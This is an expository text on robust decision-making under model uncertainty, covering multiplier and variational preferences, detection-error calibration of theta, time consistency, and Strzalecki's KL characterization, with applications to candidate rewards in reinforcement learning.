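Take a system with no controls that follows $x' = kx + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and costs $\tfrac12x^2$ per period. Its total penalized cost has the form $\tfrac12Px^2$ plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

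$$P = 1 + \frac{\gamma k^2P}{1-\gamma\sigma^2P/\theta}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $P$, and it has a usable solution only if

$$\theta \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{(1-|k|\sqrt{\gamma})^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 0.95 if none of a displacement carries over to the next period ($k=0$), 3.6 if half does, and about 63 if nine tenths does. A value of $\theta$ that is safe in one system may therefore be meaningless in a more persistent one.

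### Setting theta by what the data could reveal

The breakdown value rules out some choices of $\theta$ but doesn't determine which of the rest are reasonable. Anderson and colleagues propose choosing $\theta$ so that the feared model would be hard to distinguish from the approximating model using the available data. If the data would easily distinguish the two models, the decision maker is worrying about something the evidence has already ruled out.

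The economist starts with a trial value of $\theta$, solves the robust problem, and finds the opponent's worst-case model. Suppose that this model and the approximating model are equally likely to have produced a record of length $N$, and that a statistician picks whichever one makes the record more probable. The detection-error probability is the chance that the statistician picks wrongly. It is 50% if the two models are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart. If the probability is too low, the economist raises $\theta$ and tries again.

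If the opponent's extra drift $h$ is constant, the error probability is $\Phi(-|h|\sqrt N/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For more complicated models, Anderson and colleagues compute an upper bound, which for constant $h$ is $\tfrac12e^{-Nh^2/8}$. The bound is loose. With $h = 0.1$ and 200 observations, it gives 39%, while the true error probability is 24%.

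They apply the method to the equity premium puzzle, which is that investors in stocks earn a higher return for bearing risk than standard models can explain with plausible risk aversion. In quarterly data, the reward is about 0.25 units of expected return per unit of risk. Investors who fear misspecification demand an extra reward of exactly $|h|$. The table gives the error probabilities for 200 quarters of data, first for a model with constant drift and then for a model of household saving. It also gives the $\theta$ that produces each reward in the saving model.

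| Reward due to model doubt | Error probability, constant drift | Error probability, saving model | $\theta$, saving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24% | 23% | 0.114 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 5% | 0.057 |
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.038 |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | Below 0.1% | 0.028 |

A reward of 0.10 corresponds to a feared model that a statistician would fail to identify about one time in four, even with fifty years of data. The whole 0.25 would require investors to fear a model that the data would usually rule out. Anderson and colleagues conclude that reasonable doubt can account for a substantial part of the puzzle, but not all of it.

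The right $\theta$ also depends on the environment. In another of their examples, consumption growth has a small, persistent component, and the same $\theta$ produces a worst-case model that is easier to detect than if growth were independent from one period to the next. The parameter should change with the environment if it represents doubt about the model, but presumably not if it represents a taste for risk.

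Using the method for candidate rewards would require data on which candidate is right. Suppose a designer has records of past cases in which it later became clear whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ was the right reward. With 100 independent cases, a test to distinguish a 10% share of $r_2$ from a 17.2% share would be wrong about 14% of the time, so fearing the higher share would be reasonable. With 400 cases, the error probability is below 2%. If nobody finds out which reward was right, the number of cases is zero and the error probability is 50% for any $\theta$, so the method gives no guidance.

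### The dispute over time consistency

Larry Epstein and several co-authors objected that constraint preferences can lead people to abandon their own plans. Epstein and Schneider (2003) build the theory in *Recursive multiple-priors* on an axiom called dynamic consistency. Under this axiom, if two plans are identical up to today and one of them will be at least as good tomorrow whatever happens, that plan should be at least as good today.

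Maxmin preferences can violate this axiom. Epstein and Schneider show this with Ellsberg's urn, which, in the colours used earlier, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose the decision maker believes that between 15 and 45 of the 90 balls are black. Before the draw, "black or yellow" has a worst-case probability of 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/2, so the decision maker prefers "black or yellow". Then someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the worst-case probability is 40% for red and 33% for black, so the preference reverses. This violates the axiom because "red or yellow" is at least as good after either announcement but worse beforehand.

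To make the preferences consistent, Epstein and Schneider enlarge the set of distributions until it is "rectangular", meaning that any belief in the set about the next piece of news can be combined with any beliefs in the set about what follows it. But in the urn example, one distribution in the enlarged set combines the chance of "not yellow" when there are 45 black balls with the chance of red given "not yellow" when there are 15. This distribution gives red a probability of 5/9, although the probability is known to be 1/3. The enlargement also reverses Ellsberg's original preference. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this case but consider it natural in most economic applications.

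A KL budget for the whole future is not rectangular either. An opponent needs only about 0.01 nats to reduce the probability of an event from 1% to almost nothing. The opponent's assumptions about what follows the event then use almost none of the budget, because the event is now so unlikely. If the event happens anyway and the opponent can choose again from the original set, it can make the future look effectively as bad as it likes.

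Hansen and Sargent reply that multiplier preferences do not have this problem. The price $\theta$ is the same in every period, and the Bellman equation makes today's ranking consistent with tomorrow's. For constraint preferences, they keep track of the budget that remains. If $r_t$ is the amount left at time $t$, the opponent has to satisfy

$$r_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r_{t+1}],$$

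where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distorted and reference distributions for the next period. The opponent decides in advance how much budget to leave for each possible outcome and cannot later revise the probabilities of events that have already happened.

Epstein and Schneider object that the remaining budget depends on possibilities that never happened. Hansen and Sargent concede that their solution requires some commitment, but point out that a fixed rectangular set requires commitment too. They also compare the remaining budget to a habit, because people's past consumption affects what they want now and depended on what they once expected. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since the remaining budget, unlike a habit, can't be calculated from past consumption alone.

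Hansen and colleagues also argue that enlarging a KL budget until it is rectangular would remove almost every restriction on the opponent. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) find that this enlargement can make the decision problem degenerate once misspecification is a concern. Epstein and Schneider suggest that one could instead set a separate KL limit for each period, which is rectangular from the start. This requires specifying how the limit varies with circumstances, whereas with a single penalty weight, the opponent decides when distortion is worth the penalty.

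The objection therefore applies much more to constraint preferences than to multiplier preferences. Someone who wants a simple rule for decisions over time has good reason to choose multiplier preferences, even if a constraint is easier to interpret.

### Sims and the beliefs of a minimax agent

Another macroeconomist, Christopher Sims, made a broader criticism in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He argued that minimax rules may describe how people behave but are a poor guide to how policymakers should behave. The rules violate the sure-thing principle. Someone who applies them afresh to each set of options may also act in ways that no single set of beliefs could justify, and may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

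In the urn example, a person who holds "red or yellow" would pay a small fee to exchange it for "black or yellow". If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, they would pay again to switch back. If it is yellow, both bets win and the first fee was wasted. Either way, they would have done better to keep the original bet. Multiplier preferences with a fixed $\theta$ avoid this trap when the decision maker updates them consistently, but they still violate the sure-thing principle across states.

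Sims also worried that a policymaker who never writes down a prior may follow a procedure whose worst case implies an absurd one. He recommended making that prior explicit and discarding the result if the prior makes no sense. Anderson and colleagues' detection-error probabilities address part of this concern, because they keep the worst-case model close enough to the reference that the available data could not easily reject it. But they do not rule out beliefs that are compatible with fifty years of data and that no informed person would hold.

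Sims's other complaint is harder to answer. The monetary policy studies he reviewed dealt carefully with small errors in a model's coefficients but ignored larger uncertainties, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run or whether falling prices could spiral out of a central bank's control. He feared that talk of robustness would distract from these questions. Hansen and colleagues' opponent is more flexible than a list of uncertain coefficients, since it can introduce dynamics that the reference model lacks, but it still starts from that model and, with a small KL divergence, stays close to it.

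The studies also took the objective for granted. They all treated output above its normal level as just as undesirable as output below it, which Sims thought questionable. An opponent who can change only the probabilities of economic events cannot test that assumption. If the states are candidate rewards, the opponent can test the objective, but only by shifting weight among the candidates the designer has listed. A list of rewards that differ only in minor details would repeat the mistake Sims described. He thought minimax calculations were worth doing as one way to examine uncertainty, but not as a substitute for assessing it directly.

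## 2004 to 2006: variational preferences as the general form

By the early 2000s, economists had axioms for the maxmin rule but not for Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004), in *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity*, a working paper that became their 2006 article, found a form that covers both. Their decision maker values an option $f$ at

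$$V(f) = \min_p \big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p) \big\},$$

where $c(p)$ is what the opponent pays to use the distribution $p$. The cost can be any number from zero to infinity, and $c$ has to meet three conditions.

The penalty $c$ must be zero for at least one distribution, so that a sure return of 5 is worth exactly 5. It must be lower semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of distributions approaches $p$ and each has a penalty of at most 3, then $p$ does too. This guarantees that the opponent has a best choice. The penalty must also be convex, so that the penalty for a mixture of two distributions is at most the weighted average of their penalties. Convexity does not exclude any behaviour. Expected utility is linear in $p$, so replacing a non-convex penalty with the largest convex function below it leaves the value of every option unchanged.

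These conditions allow more than one distribution to have zero cost, and those distributions then serve together as the reference.

### The axioms

The theory uses Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 framework, in which an act yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state. Acts can therefore be mixed. For example, a half-and-half mixture of plans A and B has an equal chance of giving A's return or B's return under each candidate reward.

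Most of the axioms are familiar from ordinary expected utility. The decision maker can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Under monotonicity, an act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good overall, so raising plan B's return under $r_1$ from 5 to 6 cannot make B worse. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference, so if A is better than a sure return of 3, it remains better after we mix in a small enough chance of some terrible plan. A further axiom requires only that the decision maker prefers at least one act to another.

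The theory also keeps Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, the axiom that implies a preference for hedging. This axiom is more contentious than the others. *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large* cites theoretical and experimental challenges to it, and in some of the experiments described earlier, some people preferred ambiguity when the chance of winning was small.

### Weak certainty independence

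The new axiom concerns mixtures with a sure outcome. Suppose the chosen plan goes ahead only if a coin lands heads, and the return is otherwise 0 under both candidate rewards. This halves the returns of both plans. At $\theta = 20$, the multiplier rule gives the following values.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| The plan goes ahead for certain | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Coin toss between the plan and a sure 0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
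| Coin toss between the plan and a sure 8 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

The decision maker chooses B at full stakes but A at half stakes, because halving the stakes reduces A's possible loss from 20 to 10. Changing the fallback from 0 to 8 adds 4 to every return and to both values, so the choice stays the same.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence rules out the reversal between the first two rows. It requires that when two acts are mixed with the same sure outcome, their ranking stays the same no matter how that outcome or its weight changes. Maccheroni and colleagues' weak certainty independence requires this only for changes in the outcome, with the weight held fixed. Caution may therefore depend on the size of the stakes, but not on the guaranteed level of returns.

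Allowing the reversal has a drawback. If the coin lands before the plan starts and the plan is to go ahead, a decision maker who had chosen A would face the full stakes and so would want to switch to B.

### From the axioms to the formula

The axioms lead to the formula in four steps, given here for finitely many states.

1. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are equally good lotteries, but a coin flip between $x$ and $z$ is better than one between $y$ and $z$. Weak certainty independence lets us replace $z$ with $x$, which makes $x$ better than a coin flip between $x$ and $y$. Replacing $z$ with $y$ instead makes that coin flip better than $y$. But then $x$ is better than $y$, which is a contradiction. The ranking of lotteries therefore satisfies ordinary independence, and an expected utility function $u$ represents it.

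2. Every act has an equally good sure outcome. By monotonicity, the utility of that outcome, $I(\varphi)$, depends only on the list $\varphi$ of utilities that the act yields in each state. Changing the sure outcome in a mixture adds the same amount $k$ to every entry in the list. Weak certainty independence then implies
$$I(\varphi + k) = I(\varphi) + k,$$
a property called translation invariance.

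3. Take two acts with utilities $\varphi$ and $\psi$, and add a constant to the worse one until they are equally good. By uncertainty aversion, a mixture of the two is now at least as good as either. Subtracting the constant again gives
$$I(\alpha\varphi + (1-\alpha)\psi) \ge \alpha I(\varphi) + (1-\alpha) I(\psi),$$
so $I$ is concave.

4. At each point, a concave function has a plane that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The function is the minimum of these planes, a fact from convex duality. Each plane has the form $\sum_s p(s)\varphi(s) + c$. The slopes $p(s)$ cannot be negative, because of monotonicity, and they add up to one, because of translation invariance. They are therefore probabilities, and the constant $c$ is the cost of $p$.

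The lowest cost function that fits the preferences is

$$c^\star(p) = \sup_f \big\{ V(f) - \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] \big\}.$$

The penalty on a distribution is thus the largest amount by which the decision maker's value for any act exceeds its expected utility under that distribution. For example, at $\theta = 20$, A is worth 4.0 to the decision maker, but its expected return is almost zero under the distribution that gives $r_2$ a probability of 33%, so the penalty on that distribution is at least 4.0. For B the gap is only 0.2. The penalty is exactly 4.0 because 33% is the opponent's best reply to A.

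The same formula shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom leads to a fixed set of distributions. Under certainty independence, doubling an act's utilities doubles its value, and so doubles the gap. If a distribution gives a positive gap for even one act, we can make that gap as large as we like by raising the stakes, which have no upper limit, so the distribution's penalty must be infinite. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and the distribution belongs to the set. Weak certainty independence does not tie values to stakes in this way, so it also allows penalties between zero and infinity.

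### When choices determine the cost

Once we fix the scale of $u$, only one cost function fits a given set of preferences if utility is unbounded above or below, but several may fit if it is bounded on both sides. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) shows that the bounded case has a lowest cost function $c^\star$ and a highest cost function $d^\star$, and any convex, lower semicontinuous function between them produces the same choices.

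Suppose every return lies between 0 and 100, the reference probability of $r_2$ is 10%, and the opponent incurs a penalty of 1 for each percentage point it changes that probability. Raising it from 10% to 30% incurs a penalty of 20 but cannot reduce any plan's expected return by more than 20. The opponent therefore never gains by changing the probability, and the decision maker chooses as if they fully trusted the reference. An infinite penalty for every departure would lead to the same choices, so a finite penalty on a distribution does not show that the decision maker fears it.

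Returns in reinforcement learning are always bounded when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1. An observer who tries to infer a system's cost function from its choices alone may therefore only be able to narrow it to a range of possibilities. A designer who specifies the cost function already knows it, but may overestimate how much caution it produces.

### What different costs give

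The choice of $c$ determines how far the opponent moves and which plan the decision maker selects. The table applies four costs to the two plans, with a reference probability of 10% for $r_2$.

| Cost to the opponent | Resulting rule | Opponent's probability for $r_2$ against A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at the reference, infinite elsewhere | Expected utility | 10% | 7.0 | 4.9 |
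| Zero if $r_2$ has a probability of 5% to 20%, infinite otherwise | Maxmin | 20% | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| $20\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | Multiplier | 33% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| $20\,G(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | Mean-variance | 23.5% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The last row uses a quadratic cost based on the relative Gini index, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a factor of one half for convenience, it is

$$G(p\,\|\,q) = \frac12\left(\sum_s \frac{p(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1\right).$$

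If no payoff exceeds the mean by more than $\theta$, the opponent's best reply is $p(s) = q(s)\,[1 - (u(s) - \mathbb{E}_q[u])/\theta]$, and the value is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_q[u] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(u)}{2\theta}.$$

Mean-variance preferences, which investors have used since the 1950s to weigh expected return against variance, are therefore variational preferences within this range. The variance approximation to the multiplier rule is the same expression, because KL divergence and $G$ nearly coincide close to the reference. Further away, the Gini opponent adjusts probabilities in proportion to the shortfall in payoff, while the KL opponent adjusts them exponentially. At $\theta = 20$ this difference reverses the choice between A and B.

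Outside this range, the mean-variance formula violates monotonicity. Consider a plan that returns 0 under $r_1$ and 50 under $r_2$. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 225, so at $\theta = 20$ the formula values it at $-0.6$, which is worse than doing nothing, although the plan never returns less than 0. The formula's value peaks at 1.1, when the return under $r_2$ is about 22, and falls if that return rises further. With the Gini cost, the value stays at 1.1 because the opponent has already reduced the probability of $r_2$ to zero. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, show that the rule with the Gini cost is the best monotone approximation to the mean-variance formula. More recent research, such as *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, applies it to investment over time.

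The axioms above give no basis for choosing among KL divergence, the Gini penalty and a penalty designed for the problem at hand. A designer might, for instance, penalise the opponent less for shifting weight towards candidate rewards that came from unreliable data. Strzalecki later identified an additional axiom that singles out KL divergence.

### More and less ambiguity averse

In *Ambiguity Made Precise*, Ghirardato and Marinacci compare two people's attitudes to ambiguity by looking at their choices between an uncertain act and a sure outcome. Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob if, whenever she would choose an act over a sure outcome, he would too.

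For variational preferences, this holds exactly when Ann and Bob have the same utility function, up to a choice of units, and Ann's cost is at most Bob's for every distribution. (If utility is bounded, the comparison uses $c^\star$.) A lower cost gives the opponent more freedom, so Ann never values an act more highly than Bob does. Conversely, if her values are never higher than his, the formula for $c^\star$ gives her a cost that is never higher than his. The utility function describes attitudes to known risks, and the cost describes attitudes to ambiguity. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* extends this reading to a cost for departing from a whole set of models, where a lower cost means a greater fear that all of them are wrong.

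Reducing $\theta$ in the multiplier rule, or enlarging the set in the maxmin rule, therefore makes a decision maker more ambiguity averse. But many pairs of costs cannot be ranked this way, including those of the two rules in the table above. The maxmin rule values plan B slightly lower than the multiplier rule does, but for a plan that returns 10 under $r_1$ and $-100$ under $r_2$, the maxmin value is $-12$ and the multiplier value is about $-55$, because the KL opponent can raise the probability of $r_2$ beyond 20%.

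Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate this attitude from the uncertainty that a person perceives. They call a preference for one act over another unambiguous if no mixture with a third act can reverse it. The maxmin decision maker in the table unambiguously prefers one plan to another whenever the first is better for every probability of $r_2$ from 5% to 20%. Under the multiplier rule with unbounded utility and any finite $\theta$, a preference is unambiguous only if the preferred plan does at least as well under every candidate to which the reference gives positive probability. Raising $\theta$ makes the decision maker less cautious but does not make any more of their preferences unambiguous.

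### Convex risk measures

Researchers in finance arrived at the same mathematics from a practical problem, namely how much capital a bank or insurer should hold against a risky position. A convex risk measure gives a position with payoff $X$ the capital requirement

$$\rho(X) = \max_p \big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[-X] - c(p) \big\}.$$

This is the variational value with the sign reversed and money in place of utility. Here, translation invariance means that adding a million in cash reduces the required capital by exactly a million. Laeven and Stadje (2026) note in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that convex risk measures include many of the classical rules for setting insurance premiums.

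In finance, all payoffs are in money, but candidate rewards have no common unit or zero. Suppose we add 20 to every plan's return under $r_2$, so that A returns 10 and 0, and B returns 5 and 24. This does not change the ranking of the plans under either candidate, and A's expected return is still 2.1 higher than B's. But at $\theta = 20$, A is now worth 8.7 and B only 6.3, so the multiplier rule switches from B to A. Translation invariance does not prevent this switch, because it applies only when the same amount is added under every candidate.

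A designer therefore has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit for each candidate reward. One way to set the zero point is to measure every return relative to the same baseline policy. The choice of baseline then affects how cautious the system is and which candidates it is cautious about.

### Plans over time

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, asked which costs lead to plans that the decision maker will not later want to revise. Their consistent decision maker evaluates a plan one period at a time:

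$$V_t = u_t + \min_r \big\{ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_r[V_{t+1}] + \kappa_t(r) \big\}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the current utility, $r$ is a distribution over the next piece of news, and $\kappa_t(r)$ is the least the opponent must pay today to bring that distribution about. The preferences have this form, and are time consistent, exactly when the cost of distorting the whole future satisfies

$$c_t(p) = \kappa_t(p_{\text{next}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_p[c_{t+1}(p_{\text{later}})],$$

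where $p_{\text{next}}$ contains the probabilities of the next piece of news and $p_{\text{later}}$ is the distribution of what follows, updated by Bayes' rule once the news arrives.

Maccheroni and colleagues call this the no-gain condition, because the opponent can't lower the total penalty by choosing one distribution today and changing it tomorrow. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed twice, and the opponent wants two heads for certain. With $\theta = 1$ and no discounting, the opponent can either incur the penalty for the whole distortion today or distort the first toss today and the second tomorrow.

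| Cost | All at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.39 | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
| Gini cost $G$ | 1.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The KL penalty is the same in one stage or two, because the divergence of a sequence is the divergence of its first step plus the expected divergence of the rest. Multiplier preferences are therefore time consistent. The Gini penalty is lower in two stages, so mean-variance preferences are not time consistent. A decision maker who applies the Gini penalty to the whole future fears one set of distortions when planning and another after the first toss, and may want to change the plan.

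The Gini penalty can still be part of a consistent rule. Any convex penalty that meets the usual conditions can serve as $\kappa_t$, and working backwards from the final period then produces a penalty for the whole future that satisfies the no-gain condition. If $\kappa_t$ is the Gini penalty, this overall penalty is not the Gini penalty of the whole sequence. If every penalty is either zero or infinite, the no-gain condition reduces to Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity.

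Time consistency does not determine how caution should change over time. Hansen and Sargent keep $\theta$ constant so that caution does not fade. Maccheroni and colleagues analyse the version with $\theta/\gamma^t$ in period $t$, where caution fades. Both versions satisfy the no-gain condition, because a person who will become less cautious can allow for this in advance.

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that recursive evaluation of consumption over time also implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that a guaranteed increase in utility never makes a person more or less willing to accept ambiguity. The standard recursive form therefore cannot describe someone whose fear of ambiguity fades as they become better off.

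In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) identify the ways of updating variational preferences that keep people to their plans, rather than restricting the cost to ensure consistency. In their related work on maxmin preferences, such updating can make choices after some news depend on outcomes that the news has ruled out. Epstein and Schneider had objected to the same feature in Hansen and Sargent's constraint preferences.

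### Relaxing expected utility for known risks

When the probabilities are known, variational preferences reduce to expected utility. They therefore cannot explain the Allais paradox, in which people who know the odds favor certainty more strongly than expected utility allows under any utility function. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) criticizes this restriction because it excludes other widely used ways of evaluating known risks, including the mean-variance rule.

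In the March 2026 version of their paper, Laeven and Stadje keep the penalty $c$ but replace expected utility within each state with rank-dependent utility, which lets a person give extra weight to the best or worst outcomes of a lottery. They also change what counts as a hedge. Their decision maker likes to combine the payoffs of two equally good options, as an investor does by holding some of each, whereas Maccheroni and colleagues' decision maker likes to toss a coin between them.

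## 2011 onward: what choices reveal about the reference and the weight

Strzalecki showed in 2011 that if we add Savage's sure-thing principle to the variational axioms, the only costs left are multiples of KL divergence. The theorem also shows how much an observer can learn about the reference distribution and the penalty weight from someone's choices.

### The sure-thing principle singles out KL divergence

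Under the sure-thing principle, a return that two plans share in some event should not affect the choice between them. Suppose three candidate rewards are equally likely. Plan C returns 0 under $r_1$ and 12 under $r_2$, plan D returns 5 under both, and the two plans have the same return under $r_3$. With $\theta = 20$, the Gini cost and the KL cost give these values.

| Return of both plans under $r_3$ | C, Gini cost | D, Gini cost | C, KL cost | D, KL cost |
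|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.64 | 6.53 | 6.61 | 6.53 |
| −10 | −1.36 | −1.25 | −1.28 | −1.33 |

With the Gini cost, the choice switches from C to D, even though both plans have the same value under $r_3$. With the KL cost, the choice remains C, because $r_3$ adds the same term to the exponential sum for both plans.

Strzalecki proves that variational preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle exactly when they are multiplier preferences, with expected utility as the limiting case of infinite $\theta$. The theorem requires at least three separate events that matter to the decision maker, and a further continuity axiom if there are infinitely many states. With only two states, the principle adds almost nothing to monotonicity, because if two plans have the same return under $r_2$, the better one is the one with the higher return under $r_1$. A designer with only two candidate rewards therefore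 cannot use this theorem to justify KL divergence.

The proof goes through another family of rules, called second-order expected utility:

$$V(f) = \sum_s q(s)\,\varphi\big(u(f(s))\big).$$

Here $u$ describes the attitude to known risks, and $\varphi$ describes the attitude to uncertainty about the state. Multiplier preferences are exactly the preferences that are both in this family and variational. No other cost function produces preferences of this form, and only an exponential or linear $\varphi$ corresponds to a cost function.

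### Why the function has to be exponential

1. By translation invariance, adding the same amount $k$ to every act's utility in every state leaves the ranking of acts unchanged.

2. The sure-thing principle lets us add up the contributions of separate states. Combined with the other axioms, it yields the second-order form above, with one distribution $q$ and one increasing function $\varphi$. Uncertainty aversion makes $\varphi$ concave.

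3. By step 1, $\varphi(x+k)$ must rank acts in the same way as $\varphi(x)$. Two functions whose expected values give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point, so
$$\varphi(x+k) = \alpha(k)\,\varphi(x) + \beta(k), \qquad \alpha(k) > 0.$$

4. For simplicity, assume that $\varphi$ has a derivative. Differentiating gives $\varphi'(x+k) = \alpha(k)\varphi'(x)$, and setting $x=0$ gives $\alpha(k) = \varphi'(k)/\varphi'(0)$. Therefore
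$$\varphi'(x+k)\,\varphi'(0) = \varphi'(x)\,\varphi'(k).$$
The slope turns sums into products, as only an exponential function does, so $\varphi'(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-x/\theta}$. Because $\varphi$ is concave, the slope cannot increase, which means that $\theta$ is positive or infinite.

5. If $\theta$ is finite, $\varphi(x)$ is $-e^{-x/\theta}$, up to its unit and zero point. The exponential formula from risk-sensitive control then turns the rule into a minimum with a KL penalty. If $\theta$ is infinite, $\varphi$ is a straight line and the rule is expected utility.

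The sure-thing principle has nothing to do with entropy on its own. The KL penalty results from combining it with translation invariance.

Multiplier preferences can produce people's typical choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn if the state is the composition of the urn, so that every bet has a known chance of winning in each state. They cannot if the state is the colour of the ball drawn, because the choices then violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal reference probability, and the prize has utility 1. At $\theta = 1$, "red" is worth 0.33 and "black" 0.28, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 and "red or yellow" 0.61, which matches the typical choices. Sims's complaint about the sure-thing principle therefore applies to multiplier preferences only if the draw of the ball counts as part of the state.

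### What an observer can recover

Two sets of parameters $(\theta, u, q)$ describe the same multiplier preferences only if they have the same $q$ and their utility functions differ at most in unit and zero point. The penalty weight $\theta$ has the same unit as utility, so doubling every utility doubles $\theta$. Whether $\theta$ is finite does not depend on the unit, because only a finite $\theta$ produces violations of the ordinary independence axiom, such as the earlier switch from plan B to plan A at half stakes.

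When utility is bounded, several variational cost functions may fit the same choices, but only one of them can be a multiple of KL divergence from a reference.

The uniqueness of $q$ depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which candidate rewards do not automatically satisfy. In the earlier example, adding 20 to both plans' returns under $r_2$ switched the choice from B to A at $\theta = 20$. This addition multiplies the $r_2$ term in the exponential formula by $e^{-1}$, which affects the ranking exactly as lowering the reference probability of $r_2$ from 10% to 3.9% would. Someone who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the designer considers $r_2$ unlikely or has chosen a zero point that makes returns under it higher.

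Using a single penalty weight for several reference models is also an assumption. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies the sure-thing characterization to statistics, with a separate preference for each possible value of an unknown parameter. Each value then has its own reference distribution and penalty weight. The weights are equal only under an additional axiom, called uniform misspecification concern.

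### Is it only risk aversion?

Ann and Bob each bet on red from Ellsberg's Urn I, whose mix of red and black is unknown. The bet pays 1 or nothing, and both give red a reference probability of one half. Ann has utility $u(z) = z$ for money and a penalty weight of $\theta = 1$. Bob fully trusts the reference but is risk averse, with utility $-e^{-z}$. Strzalecki uses their preferences to illustrate a general problem. Both value the bet at a sure 0.38, and they agree on every other bet whose payoff depends only on the state.

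More generally, a multiplier decision maker with utility $u$ ranks such bets exactly as an expected-utility maximizer with the more concave utility $-e^{-u/\theta}$ would, so an observer cannot recover $u$ or $\theta$ from these choices. A sceptic could therefore argue that "robustness" is just more risk aversion.

Ann and Bob differ on Urn II, which holds exactly 50 balls of each colour. Ann values a bet on red from Urn II at 0.5, because she applies the penalty only where she doubts the probabilities. Bob values it at 0.38, the same as the bet on Urn I. Only Ann makes Ellsberg's choices. No single utility function for money can describe her behaviour towards both urns, so her caution is not ordinary risk aversion.

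The argument doesn't require known probabilities. Strzalecki also gives a version with two sources of uncertainty, $a$ and $b$, where the decision maker has subjective probabilities for both but is more averse to uncertainty about $b$. The opponent can then distort only the distribution over $b$:

$$V(f) = \min_{p_b} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{p_b}\big[\mathbb{E}_{q_a}[u(f)]\big] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,q_b) \Big\}.$$

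In reinforcement learning, $a$ could be chance events in the environment and $b$ could be which candidate reward is right. Suppose a policy returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. At $\theta = 10$, it is worth 5 if the difference comes from chance events and about 3.8 if it comes from the choice of reward. To get this result, a designer has to average over chance events within each candidate, then apply the exponential formula across candidates. Applying the formula to the return of each run would make the system averse to ordinary noise as well.

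Choices like Ann's still do not reveal her motive. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) points out that Ellsberg's choices might reflect different attitudes to risk from different sources rather than doubt about the probabilities. A representation theorem compactly describes behaviour, and the story about an opponent is only one way to interpret that description. This matters less to a designer who sets $\theta$ deliberately and knows why.

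Nehring also questions whether a robust person should have a complete ranking. In his version of Pascal's wager, someone faces more than 20 rival faiths and has no idea which god exists, if any. Each faith on its own seems attractive compared with a secular life, but choosing a faith at random is worse than a secular life whichever god exists, or if none does. Nehring concludes that the person has no good grounds to choose any one faith. On this view, robustness depends on which options are available, whereas multiplier preferences value each option independently of the alternatives.

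### Measuring theta with two urns

Ellsberg's urns also provide a way to measure $\theta$. If someone does not care which colour they bet on in Urn I, their reference probability for each colour is one half. Give the prize a utility of 1 and its absence a utility of 0. A bet on Urn II is then worth 0.5, and a bet on Urn I is worth

$$-\theta\log\frac{1+e^{-1/\theta}}{2}.$$

| $\theta$ | Value of a bet on the unknown urn | Premium for the known urn |
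|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The premium falls steadily as $\theta$ rises, so an observed premium determines $\theta$. For $\theta$ of 1 or more, the premium is roughly $1/(8\theta)$.

In practice, people state values in money, so Strzalecki's procedure uses two sure amounts. Suppose a person values a 100-dollar bet at 40 dollars on the known urn and 30 dollars on the unknown one. The first amount gives the curvature of the utility function. If utility is a power of the money won, the exponent is about 0.76. Then 30 dollars has a utility of about 0.40 on the scale where the prize has utility 1, so the premium is about 0.10 and $\theta$ is about 1.25. Strzalecki suggests comparing such estimates with the values of $\theta$ that economists calibrate from macroeconomic data.

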